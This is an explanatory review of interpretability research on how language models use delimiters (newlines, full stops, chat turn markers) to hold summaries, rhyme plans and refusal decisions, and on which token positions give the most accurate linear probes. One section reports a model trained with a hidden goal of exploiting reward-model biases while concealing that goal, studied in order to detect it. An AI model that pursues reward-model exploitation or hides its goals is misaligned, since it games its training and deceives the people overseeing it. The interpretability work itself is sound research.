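| Compare the delimiter with the start token after rescaling | Clearly different | Cosine similarity near 1, if the sink has a massive activation |
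| Swap in the activation of the same delimiter from another text | The output changes to fit the other text | The output hardly changes |

Only the swap shows whether the model uses the information. Zero ablation is not a substitute, because setting a sink to zero can do great damage even though the sink holds no information. The attention it was absorbing then goes to other tokens. Su and colleagues describe an extreme case in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that divides its feed-forward blocks into 6,144 parts called experts. Removing three of the experts that produce its massive activations caused the sinks to collapse and ruined the model's performance.

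## Newlines and turn markers as places for plans and decisions

A delimiter that isn't a sink could hold more than a summary of the text before it. A newline in a poem comes just before the next line, and the markers after a user's message come just before the reply. If a model decides at these tokens what to write next, they are good places to look for its plans. Researchers found that three models rely on the newline when choosing a rhyme, but most of the other models they tested do not. The markers before a reply show whether a model is about to refuse, though this signal may be little more than its choice of the next word.

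### Summaries, plans and decisions

A summary describes text that the model has already read, and a plan describes text that it has yet to write. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count an internal representation as a plan only if it meets two conditions:

- It causes the model to produce a particular word or idea at least two tokens later.
- It causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for that word or idea.

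One of their prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". In Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" were active at "is" and made "an" more likely. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. The smallest Qwen3 models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The plan in Qwen3-14B sits at an ordinary word, so a model doesn't need a delimiter to hold a plan, though this one reaches only two tokens ahead.

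A probe's ability to predict a later word doesn't by itself show that the model is planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of the coming numbers, but the task requires no planning. Similarly, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next in any case, so representing "Austin" has not affected the words before it.

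A decision determines which of several courses of action the model takes, such as answering a question or declining to. It doesn't have to specify any later word. Changing the decision but not the request should change the whole reply, not just its opening.

These distinctions matter for reading a model's intent. If a user asks for help with fraud, a model that will refuse and a model that will help may both represent that the request is about fraud. A probe that detects this representation has found a summary of the user's message, and we can't infer from it what the model will do.

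### Rhymes chosen at a newline

The best evidence for a plan at a delimiter comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it got there, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second model that imitates the feed-forward blocks using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once. They then traced the word "rabbit" back through these features:

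1. Features at "it" activate features for rhymes with that sound.
2. The rhyme features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline.
3. While the model writes the second line, the "rabbit" features promote a comparison, which leads to the word "like".
4. At the end of the line, they raise the probability of "rabbit" itself.

The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding one for "green". They made this change at one token at a time, and it affected the line's last word only when made at the newline. When they suppressed "rabbit" alone, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also added "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the added word.

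The "green" result is the most convincing because "green" doesn't rhyme with anything in the poem, yet the model wrote a line leading up to it. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. If the newline only summarized the first line by recording the sound of "grab it", changing it could only have produced another rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one.

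### Topics at paragraph breaks

A newline might also hold a plan for a whole paragraph. To test this, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, had a model write several paragraphs, saved its activations at a double newline, and inserted them at the double newline of a blank prompt. The model then continued writing with no other information about the original text. The researchers compared the result with the real next paragraph by measuring the cosine similarity of their text embeddings, which is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings.

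| Source of the text, Llama-3.2-3B | Similarity to the real next paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Blank prompt with the saved activations | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt with the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Text decoded from the activations by a trained linear map | 0.55 |
| Full original context | 0.82 |

The activations at the paragraph break therefore carry about as much information about the coming paragraph as five of its tokens. The trained map usually recovered the general subject but few details.

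To find out when this information appears, Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the transfer in Gemma-2-9B with tokens on either side of the break. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the double newline and 0.65 after it. The researchers conclude that the model does little planning beyond the paragraph it is writing.

The jump at the newline is real, but the method exaggerates it. If an activation comes from the middle of a paragraph about blockchain, the natural continuation is more text about blockchain, so the model could already have a plan for the next paragraph that the test doesn't detect.

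It is also doubtful that the newline holds a plan. Pochinkov and colleagues fixed the topics in advance. One of their prompts asks for a paragraph on cleaning a house followed by one on monster trucks, so at the newline the model may have just looked up its next instruction. Their test used a blank prompt, which left the model no other source for the topic, so it can't show that the model relies on the newline when it can still read the instruction directly. They also found that a double newline causes a plan to form in some cases but not generally.

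### Readable in many models, used in few

Rhyming couplets make it easier to test whether a model relies on the newline. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. The probes did well at the newline and at the last word of the first line, whereas probes looking that far ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

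The signal at the newline grew with model size. Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate a probe was at the newline than at the first token of the second line. In Google's Gemma 3 family, this gap rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest ones.

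Patching gave a very different result. The researchers took pairs of first lines, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They replaced a single token's activations at all layers with those from the other line, then counted how often the second line rhymed with the last word of the other first line.

| Model | Last word of the first line replaced | Newline replaced |
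|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the newline. Its two percentages add up to more than 100 because the newline comes after the last word and takes in information from it, so replacing the last word also changes the newline.

In this model, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the newline partway through the layers. Replacing the last word works in the early layers and stops working around layer 30, when replacing the newline begins to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of the transfer, and three of them give at least 95% of their attention at the newline to the last word. When Ma and Rui changed only what these five heads carried from the last word to the newline, 57% of the lines switched rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced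 the newline's whole activation at the best layer. The comma just before the newline had almost no effect. These figures come from only five pairs of lines and varied widely between pairs.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a similar result by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations as it writes. They computed the vector by subtracting the mean activation for lines with one rhyme from the mean for lines with another, then added 1.5 times that vector at a single token. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all 23 models they tested. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

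Size alone can't explain this pattern, since a model with 9 billion parameters uses the newline and one with 70 billion doesn't. Tokenization alone can't explain it either. Gemma treats the comma and the newline as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one, but the smaller Gemma 3 models don't use the newline even though it is a separate token for them too.

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads, 30.3 and 31.15, that attend throughout the second line to both the newline and the word before it. In four couplets, changing only these heads' outputs reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect. Because the heads also attend directly to the first line's last word, the newline is only a partial bottleneck, like the commas in Pythia-2.8b.

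### A plan or a memory of the last word

Changing the rhyme at the last word of a couplet's first line doesn't prove that a model had a plan there. If researchers replace "fright" with "fear" inside the model, it will have a different word to rhyme with when it processes later tokens. A model that chose a rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond in the same way.

Maar and colleagues therefore checked whether the rest of the second line prepares for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model supply the missing word. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, even though it no longer had a reason to rhyme, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards that rhyme. Steering also changed the words in the middle of the line, so the rhyme influences more than the last word in these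 models.

Hanna and Ameisen are more sceptical. They found that when Qwen3 models write couplets, they often identify a rhyme ahead of time but don't work backwards from it. The two results are compatible if these models generally become more likely to produce words that fit a rhyme, without representing a specific word in advance. That would be a much weaker plan than Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit".

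Maar and colleagues found the same pattern in questions with a one-noun answer. In all 23 models, steering at the end of the question changed both the noun and the "a" or "an" before it. But the steering vectors came from questions that called for different nouns, so they may have changed which question the model was answering. The end of a question could hold a summary of what the user wants, which the model later uses to work out the answer.

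### Newlines that don't affect the rhyme

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, applied the method from the Claude study to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. One prompt was a four-line poem with "about" at the end of the third line and the last word of the fourth line missing. Jacopin suppressed features for rhymes with "about", added a feature for "around", and repeated the change at every token.

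In Gemma 2 2B, intervening at any of the three newlines left the probability of "around" at about 5 in 100 million, the same as without intervention. Intervening at the final token of the prompt raised it to 0.457. Jacopin also examined 444 combinations of prompts and added features across three transcoders. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of these combinations, always at the final token.

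The high value at the final token is unsurprising because the model computes the next word from the activation there, so adding a feature that promotes "around" affects the output almost directly. Random features also usually promoted their own words most strongly at that token, though far less than the "around" feature did. The poem was also nearly complete, so the model had little left to plan.

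A second experiment dealt with this by ending the prompt at the newline, so that the model had to write the whole fourth line. Steering at the newline strongly affected how the line began, but not its rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. When the added word was "around", a typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

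Jacopin had to choose features by the words they promote, because the open transcoders lacked the tools to trace a plan back from the finished line. Those features may not be the ones that hold a plan. A third experiment used activation patching, which avoids this problem because it needs no features. Jacopin copied the newline's activation at every layer between two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took on the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch, a difference that could be chance.

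Gemma 2 2B matched the poem's own rhyme in only 28% of unpatched lines, so the patch might have switched the rhyme in only about 350 lines even if the newline had carried the whole rhyme. It switched 11, so few that the newline can't be where this model stores the rhyme. The same test was impossible in Llama 3.2 1B, which almost never rhymed on these prompts.

### How a rhyme can be readable and unused

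The newline's activation in Gemma 2 2B differed between the two poems and encoded which word had ended the third line. After the patch, the model opened the fourth line with the other poem's word 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch. The information at the newline therefore had some effect on the next word but almost none on the rhyme.

The probing and patching results can both be right. At a newline, the model has to predict the first word of the next line, and the last word of the previous line is useful for that. Once an attention head has copied that word to the newline, a probe there can predict which rhymes are likely. But when the model reaches the end of the next line, its heads can still read the original word directly. If they do, patching the newline makes no difference. Ma and Rui also mention that the newline may pick up the rhyme passively, without anything later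 reading it.

Larger models may copy more information to the newline because they represent the text in more detail. The probe signal could then grow with scale in all three families even if only one model depends on that information.

The negative results don't refute the Claude study, and Jacopin doesn't think they do. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far more capable than any of the four models, and Gemma 3 shows that reliance on the newline can appear as a model grows from 12 to 27 billion parameters. For the same reason, these studies can't show what today's frontier models do at a newline.

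### Markers between a message and a reply

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text. The software around it adds special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and whose turn is next. In Llama 2's chat format, for instance, the reply comes right after a marker that closes the user's instruction. Other formats use labels such as "Assistant", often with newlines around them.

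Turn markers are the same in every conversation, so any difference between their activations must come from the earlier text. Like a full stop after a sentence, they also show that the message is complete, which its last word can't do. The model computes the first word of its reply from the activation at the last marker.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the instruction with the last marker before the reply. Researchers had usually read only the last token of the prompt, where it is hard to distinguish a judgment that a request is harmful from a decision to refuse it. The two normally occur together, because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones.

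To separate them, Zhao and colleagues looked at the model's mistakes. They first located two reference groups of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which group the activations for the mistakes were closer to.

| Request and response | At the last token of the instruction | At the last marker |
|---|---|---|
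| Harmful, but the model accepts | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations at the last token of the instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last turn marker group by what the model is about to do. In the terms used for newlines, the first is a summary and the second is closer to a decision. Among the neighbouring tokens the researchers checked, only the last token of the instruction had activations that grouped consistently by harmfulness.

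They also tested whether the harmfulness direction represents harm. They gave the model a harmless instruction, then asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The result for harmfulness is good evidence, because a direction that only produced refusals would be unlikely to make a model say "Certainly". The result for refusal is weaker evidence, because "No" is itself a refusal word, and a direction that promotes such words would keep the answer at "No" even if it had also changed the model's judgment.

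### Harmfulness after the end of the message

Zhao and colleagues' results don't mean that information about harm disappears at the markers. An activation belongs to the closer group according to whatever varies most, and a smaller difference can survive beneath it. Suppose that at the last marker the first coordinate represents harmfulness and the second represents refusal:

- Refused harmful requests are at (1, 4).
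- Accepted harmless requests are at (0, 0).
- An accepted harmful request is at (1, 0).

The accepted harmful request is 4 units from the first group and 1 unit from the second, so it appears to belong with the harmless requests. But its first coordinate still marks it as harmful, and a probe on that coordinate would detect it.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues noticed that features for harmful requests were often active on the newlines between the user's message and the label "Assistant". They cite this as one of several cases in which the model stores important information at delimiters. The observation came from individual examples, and they didn't measure how much the model depends on those newlines.

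The separation may also depend on training. *HARC*, a method published in July 2026, starts from the same finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. To make models safer, it fine-tunes them to couple the two directions in both the prompt and the reply. If this works as intended, a model's decision whether to refuse should match its judgment of harmfulness more often.

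### A decision or the next word

The model chooses its first word at the last marker, and many refusals begin with a stock phrase such as "Sorry". A probe that predicts refusal there may therefore be detecting the upcoming "Sorry" rather than a decision about the whole reply. Jacopin's results show how much the two can differ, since steering at the final token of the prompt almost always determined the first word of a line but did not change its ending.

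In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues largely accept this reading. They describe the refusal direction as shallow because it directly produces the words of a refusal, and they do not settle whether models have a more general concept of declining to answer.

To test whether the last turn marker holds information about more than the next word, researchers could compare replies that start with the same word, such as "I apologize" and "I recommend". If the marker still distinguished refusals from helpful replies, the first word alone could not explain the difference. Patching the marker should then change how the reply continues, even if the researchers kept "I" fixed.

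Lindsey and colleagues give a more detailed account of one such choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku, between answering a factual question and admitting ignorance. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized because it didn't recognize the name. Features for the chat format activate "can't answer" features by default, and features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. When the researchers boosted the features for known answers, the model named a sport for Batkin, apparently at random. The boost switched the model from apologizing to answering, but the question asked for a one-word answer, so here too the decision was nearly all in the first word.

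Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the entire reply from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the newline after the prompt. The decoded outline matched the subject of the real one at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal detail with it in only 24%. The prompt already gives the subject, so there is little evidence that this small model had planned the reply before starting it.

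### Goals that are active in every conversation

Chat formatting can also activate something other than a summary of the message or a decision about the reply. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in training, by exploiting their known biases. The model had also learned not to reveal this goal. One bias favored poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

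A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short chat prompts the researchers tried. When they removed the chat formatting from the same texts, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. The feature received its input from features that respond to the format of a conversation.

The model also used this information. In one example, suppressing the features related to the biases reduced the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The link to behaviour was weaker in another example, where the model was asked for the best ingredient for a soup and said "chocolate", another of the biases. Features unrelated to reward models contributed most to that answer.

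The feature for a goal like this is just as active when the user's question gives the model no opportunity to pursue the goal. It can therefore show that the model has learned the goal, but not whether the reply that follows will pursue it.

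## Which token positions give the most accurate probes

A probe can be trained on a turn marker, a newline, a full stop, an ordinary word, or many tokens at once. Few studies have compared these choices directly, and their results differ on which is best. For text that a model reads, the last token usually works at least as well as any other choice. Sentence-final punctuation did better than random tokens, but not better than the best-chosen ones, in the one experiment that tested it separately. For text that a model writes, averaging over many tokens has worked best, though on a measure other than probe accuracy.

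### Six rules

In a text of $T$ tokens with activations $h_1, \dots, h_T$, a linear probe gives token $t$ the score $s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$.

| Rule | What the probe uses |
|---|---|
| Last token | $h_T$ |
| Sentence-final punctuation | $h_t$ at the mark that ends each sentence |
| Content token | $h_a$, where $a$ is a chosen word, such as the exact answer to a question |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$ |
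| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Learned attention | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$, with $\alpha_t = \dfrac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{m=1}^{T} \exp(q \cdot h_m)}$ |

For a linear probe, averaging the activations and averaging the scores give the same number, because $w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$. The results differ if the probe turns each score into a probability before averaging. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores, which makes it possible to see which tokens raised the average.

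The mean of the token scores can hide a single high score, while the maximum is prone to false alarms. If one token in a text of 100 scores 10 and the others score 0, the maximum is 10 but the mean is only 0.1, and another 100 tokens scoring 0 would halve the mean. With the maximum, however, a single harmless token above the threshold sets off the alarm. If each harmless token has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text of 200 tokens sets off the alarm with probability $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

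Learned attention can imitate other rules. Training adjusts the vector $q$ along with the probe's weights. If $q$ is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the mean. If $q$ strongly favours the last token, the result is the last token's activation. *Monkey Jump* (2026) gives this as the reason learned attention did about as well as the last token in its tests, where a probe had to identify which task a text came from. The same tests compared the last token with single tokens 10, 20 and 30 places before the end, and later tokens gave higher accuracy.

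*PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 pooling rules, two of which would handle delimiters badly. One averages only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it discards any summary at a comma or full stop. Another weights each token by the attention it receives, averaged over all heads in a layer. In a model with attention sinks, that rule would give most of the weight to tokens whose content the heads hardly use.

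### Punctuation against other tokens in the same text

The closest test of punctuation is in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, from November 2026. In it, GPT-OSS-20B moves an agent through a grid of walls and open cells, reasoning in words before each move. To find out which move the model favoured at a given token, the researchers cut off its reasoning there and made it answer immediately. That answer (up, down, left or right) became the token's label, and a probe had to predict the label from the token's activation, a task on which guessing would score 0.25.

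The researchers compared sentence-final punctuation with random tokens and with the "loudest" token in each sentence. A token's loudness is the logarithm of the total probability that the Jacobian lens (J-Lens) assigns to their list of 446 tokens related to direction, which includes "left", its translations and arrows. For example, a total probability of 0.8 gives a loudness of about −0.22. The lens converts a middle-layer activation into probabilities for the words the model is close to producing, using the average effect of small changes at that layer on the final layer.

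A loud activation is strongly related to direction, but you can't tell which direction from its loudness. When the researchers used the lens itself to choose among the four moves, it scored 0.266, close to chance. They therefore used loudness only to choose which tokens to probe, which requires no labels, and then trained probes on those tokens. The table shows the results for linear probes using one token per sentence.

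| Probe trained on | Tested on loudest tokens | Tested on random tokens | Tested on sentence-final punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudest tokens | 0.606 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Random tokens | 0.570 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| Sentence-final punctuation | 0.489 | 0.413 | 0.580 |

Probes trained and tested on the same kind of token scored 0.580 on punctuation, 0.509 on random tokens and 0.606 on the loudest tokens. Punctuation is a fairly good place to read the model's next move, and it is much easier to find than the loudest token. More flexible probes with a hidden layer gave the same ranking, scoring 0.657 on punctuation, 0.584 on random tokens and 0.677 on the loudest.

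Punctuation looks less special in the middle row, where a probe trained on random tokens did only slightly better at punctuation (0.518) than at random tokens (0.509), but clearly better at the loudest tokens (0.570). If punctuation held more information about the next move in the same form as other tokens, this probe should have done clearly better at punctuation too. Most of punctuation's advantage appeared only when the probe was trained on punctuation.

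One likely reason is that sentence-final tokens resemble each other. A probe trained to find the next move in the activations of full stops has less unrelated variation to deal with than one trained on random tokens, which include nouns, digits and brackets. Training on full stops may also teach a probe a pattern that exists only there, which would explain why the punctuation probe fell to 0.413 on random tokens.

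Some of the loudest tokens' advantage over punctuation (0.606 versus 0.580) may come from reading a direction the model had just written, because this comparison included the direction words, which were the loudest tokens of all. Accuracy still rose with loudness in a separate analysis that excluded direction words and their neighbours. It also rose when the label came from the grid rather than the model's own answer. In that test, linear probes trained on loud tokens predicted whether the goal was to the left or right of the agent, and their accuracy went from 0.60 on the quietest tenth of tokens to 0.91 on the loudest.

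The sampling method also had a large effect. A linear probe scored 0.655 when it was trained and tested on 20 random tokens from each chain of reasoning, instead of one from each sentence. That is higher than any score in the table, so the differences between columns are more informative than the scores themselves.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer. Probes on the 20 loudest tokens in each chain of reasoning outperformed probes on random tokens by 0.12 to 0.16 at every layer tested, while accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20. But the experiment covers only one environment and one decodable property. The researchers didn't run the punctuation comparison in their second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because its chains were too long.

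### When a truth probe reads the last word

Apart from any summaries they hold, full stops also help probes because they all begin as the same vector. A probe that reads a statement's last word also picks up which word it is.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured how much the final full stop matters, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." With the full stop, the last token is the same in both sentences, so at layer 0, which holds only the embeddings, a probe gets identical input for the true and false versions and its AUROC is exactly 0.500. Without the full stop, the last tokens are "star" and "planet", and the AUROC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 across six models (range 0.480 to 0.549), even though no layer had yet processed the sentence.

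A word can reveal the answer in this way if statements ending in it are more often true than false in the dataset. The leak at layer 0 is small, and in at least one model the score fell below chance, but the effect on the study's conclusions was larger. Vicidomini compared a probe that uses the whole activation with one that uses a single direction. The whole-activation probe's average advantage shrank from 0.094 with the full stop to 0.016 without it, and vanished in one model. A researcher who left out the full stop could have concluded that these models store truth along a single direction, when much of that direction would have encoded which word came last.

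Marks and Tegmark found the same confound. In their plots of LLaMA-2 activations at the last word, statements ending in "China" sometimes formed a separate cluster, whether they were true or false.

The full stop doesn't completely remove the confound, because it guarantees identical inputs only at layer 0. An attention head in the first layer can copy the last word into the full stop. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) show in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* how quickly a signal can reach a token. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems with an earlier answer replaced by a wrong one, and trained probes to detect the error. At the last token, AUROC was exactly 0.500 at layer 0 in all five model variants, then rose by 0.38 to 0.41 in a single layer.

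One layer is very unlikely to be enough to check the arithmetic. Much of the early signal probably comes from surface differences, such as an unusually large or small number or a wrong unit, which attention can copy to the last token immediately. Goel and colleagues found that their probes could detect types of error absent from the training data, so the probes had not just learned one kind of mistake. But they could still be using features that several kinds of mistake share.

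Their best result, an AUROC of 0.997 in Llama-3.1-8B, came from averaging over all tokens. Averaging makes the confound harder to control because the average includes the wrong number itself. Even at layer 0, the mean embedding depends on which words and digits appear in the text, so comparing texts with identical last tokens doesn't remove the confound.

Content tokens are the most exposed to this confound, but they can also be very informative. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* notes that Orgad and colleagues had already found that information about truthfulness concentrates at exact-answer tokens, such as the end of "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland". Probing these tokens made a model's errors easier to detect, but the detectors did not transfer well between datasets. Exact-answer tokens are also harder to find than full stops, because a program first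 has to work out which words are the answer.

### The last token against the mean and the maximum

Most comparisons don't test punctuation separately. They compare the last token of the text, which may or may not be punctuation, with rules that combine many tokens.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examines probes that judge whether a described case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Each probe's direction is the difference between Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's mean activations on compliant and violating cases. The table averages the results over 20 areas of regulation.

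| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over response tokens | 0.932 |
| Word-count classifier, no activations | 0.896 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |
| Random direction, best layer chosen | 0.714 |

The last token gave the highest score, and the choice of pooling rule changed the score by almost 0.1. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.896, higher than two of the four pooling rules. A random direction scored 0.714 when the researchers picked its best layer, so the probes should be compared with that figure rather than 0.5. The mean over all tokens did not clearly beat this baseline in 9 of the 20 areas.

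Probes on the mean over all tokens are less accurate, probably because the mean includes text that doesn't help the probe. Sadhu and colleagues found that deleting the rule, or replacing it with one from another area, left the probe's accuracy unchanged. The probe was detecting signs of a violation in the case alone, so the rule's tokens only diluted the average.

Probes on the last token work well only if the relevant material is near the end of the text. When the researchers changed the order so that the text ended with a shortened rule instead of the case, the last-token score dropped from 0.952 to 0.668, below the score for a random direction. The last token can attend to everything before it, but here its activation mostly reflected the text just before it.

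In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the rules for two properties, truthfulness and sentiment, in three larger models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). The truthfulness probes had to separate true from false answers to questions about common misconceptions, and the sentiment probes had to separate positive from negative Yelp reviews.

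| Property | Model | AUROC at last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

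The maximum was worse in all six cases, but the comparison was unfair. For the maximum, Sadeghi and Becker computed the probe's direction from last tokens and then applied it to every token, while for the mean they computed a new direction from averaged activations. They point out that the result shows only that a last-token direction doesn't carry over to other tokens, and that they didn't try a direction fitted to all positions. The punctuation probes in the grid experiment also lost accuracy when the researchers tested them on other tokens.

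The differences between the last token and the mean were small. The mean was significantly worse for truthfulness in LLaMA and Gemma, and none of its gains on sentiment were significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The sentiment results also show that a good reading position needn't be a delimiter. The researchers cut each review to its first 120 words, so longer reviews often ended mid-sentence. Probes on the last token still reached an AUROC of at least 0.968. A reader would usually know the writer's opinion well before the cut, and any late token can draw on the same evidence.

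### How the property and the length of the text change the result

Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging over tokens does not hurt sentiment probes because a review expresses sentiment throughout. But when probing for truthfulness, the early tokens of an answer such as "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" are the same whether the answer turns out true or false, so including them in the average adds no useful information. The mean works best when many tokens carry the property, and the last token works best when the property depends on the completed statement.

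The maximum may work better when a property shows up in only a few words. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested environmental, social and governance content, three kinds that matter to investors. The last token did best for environmental content, while the maximum did best for social and governance content. The paper suggests that the environmental task was easy enough that the last token held all the information needed, while the harder tasks depended on a few strong signals. This version of the maximum builds a new vector from the highest value of each signal across the text, which may avoid the mismatch that lowered the scores in Sadeghi and Becker's test.

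The best token position can differ between datasets, even for the same property. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) tested whether probes can recognise rhetorical questions, using Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On one dataset, averaging the last 5 or 10 tokens, or only the tokens of the question, sometimes did slightly better than using the last token in the middle layers. On another dataset, made up of paragraphs, these averages were less stable and often did worse.

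Length affects the mean in a way that is easy to calculate for some datasets. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used pairs of texts in which the same claim ends with either "Yes" or "No". Because of the causal mask, all activations before the last token are identical within a pair. For a text of $L$ tokens, subtracting one mean from the other therefore leaves

$$\bar{h}^{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}^{\text{no}} = \frac{1}{L}\left(h_L^{\text{yes}} - h_L^{\text{no}}\right)$$

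The mean adds no information here because it only divides the last-token difference by the length. On 5,030 statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the two differences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99999.

Dividing by the length does no harm within one pair, but it changes how much each pair contributes to a probe. In a difference of means, a 100-token claim counts only a tenth as much as a 10-token claim with an equally large last-token difference. Reading the last token instead raised the AUROC of difference-of-means probes by 0.022. It also reduced how often two probes made the same error, by nine percentage points on a dataset with long claims but by less than one on Marks and Tegmark's short statements.

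Last-token probes can also fail on long inputs if the software truncates the text. On one benchmark, typical cases were longer than the input limit Sadhu and colleagues set, and their last-token probe scored 0.46, or only 0.53 with the best choice of layer. The probe read the last token before the cut, which could not attend to the rest of the case. Splitting a long text into pieces and probing the end of each would avoid this, but would require a way to combine the scores.

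### Text that the model writes

In all the comparisons since the grid experiment, the model read text it was given. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, studied activations from text that a model was writing. They gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images, without the images themselves, and asked it to imagine what each scene would look like. They pooled the final-layer activations from the first 128 tokens of each reply.

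They measured kernel alignment instead of training a probe. They computed how similar every pair of replies was, using the pooled activations, and how similar the corresponding pair of images was, using a vision model. Kernel alignment measures how well these two sets of similarities agree. It is 1 if they match perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

| Pooling over generated tokens | Alignment with images |
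|---|---|
| Mean | 0.411 |
| Maximum | 0.351 |
| Attention weights | 0.293 |
| Best single position | 0.291 |

The mean did much better than any single position. Learned attention could have matched it by giving every token the same weight, so its low score reflects the weights it learned in this experiment, not a limit of the method. When the researchers split the replies into thirds, a mixture of all three also did better than any single third, including on math problems, science questions and protein descriptions.

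Averaging over the prompt produced no such gain. The mean of the prompt's activations scored 0.184, about the same as individual tokens near its end. Every generated token can attend to the whole caption, but early prompt tokens can't attend to the rest of it, so they contribute little.

Wang and colleagues conclude that different generated tokens hold complementary information about the scene. Replies tended to open generally, restate the request, recall relevant facts, and then give a description, and alignment changed from phase to phase. With the model's thinking mode off, starting the reply with "Let me recall what I know" sharply raised alignment, although the phrase contains nothing about the scene.

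Probe accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. When Qwen3-14B processed replies written by a weaker model, OLMo3-7B-Think, averaging over more tokens raised the score at first and then lowered it. Wang and colleagues suspect that later tokens contradicted information encoded in Qwen. In one reply, OLMo placed a Dublin power station in Ontario.

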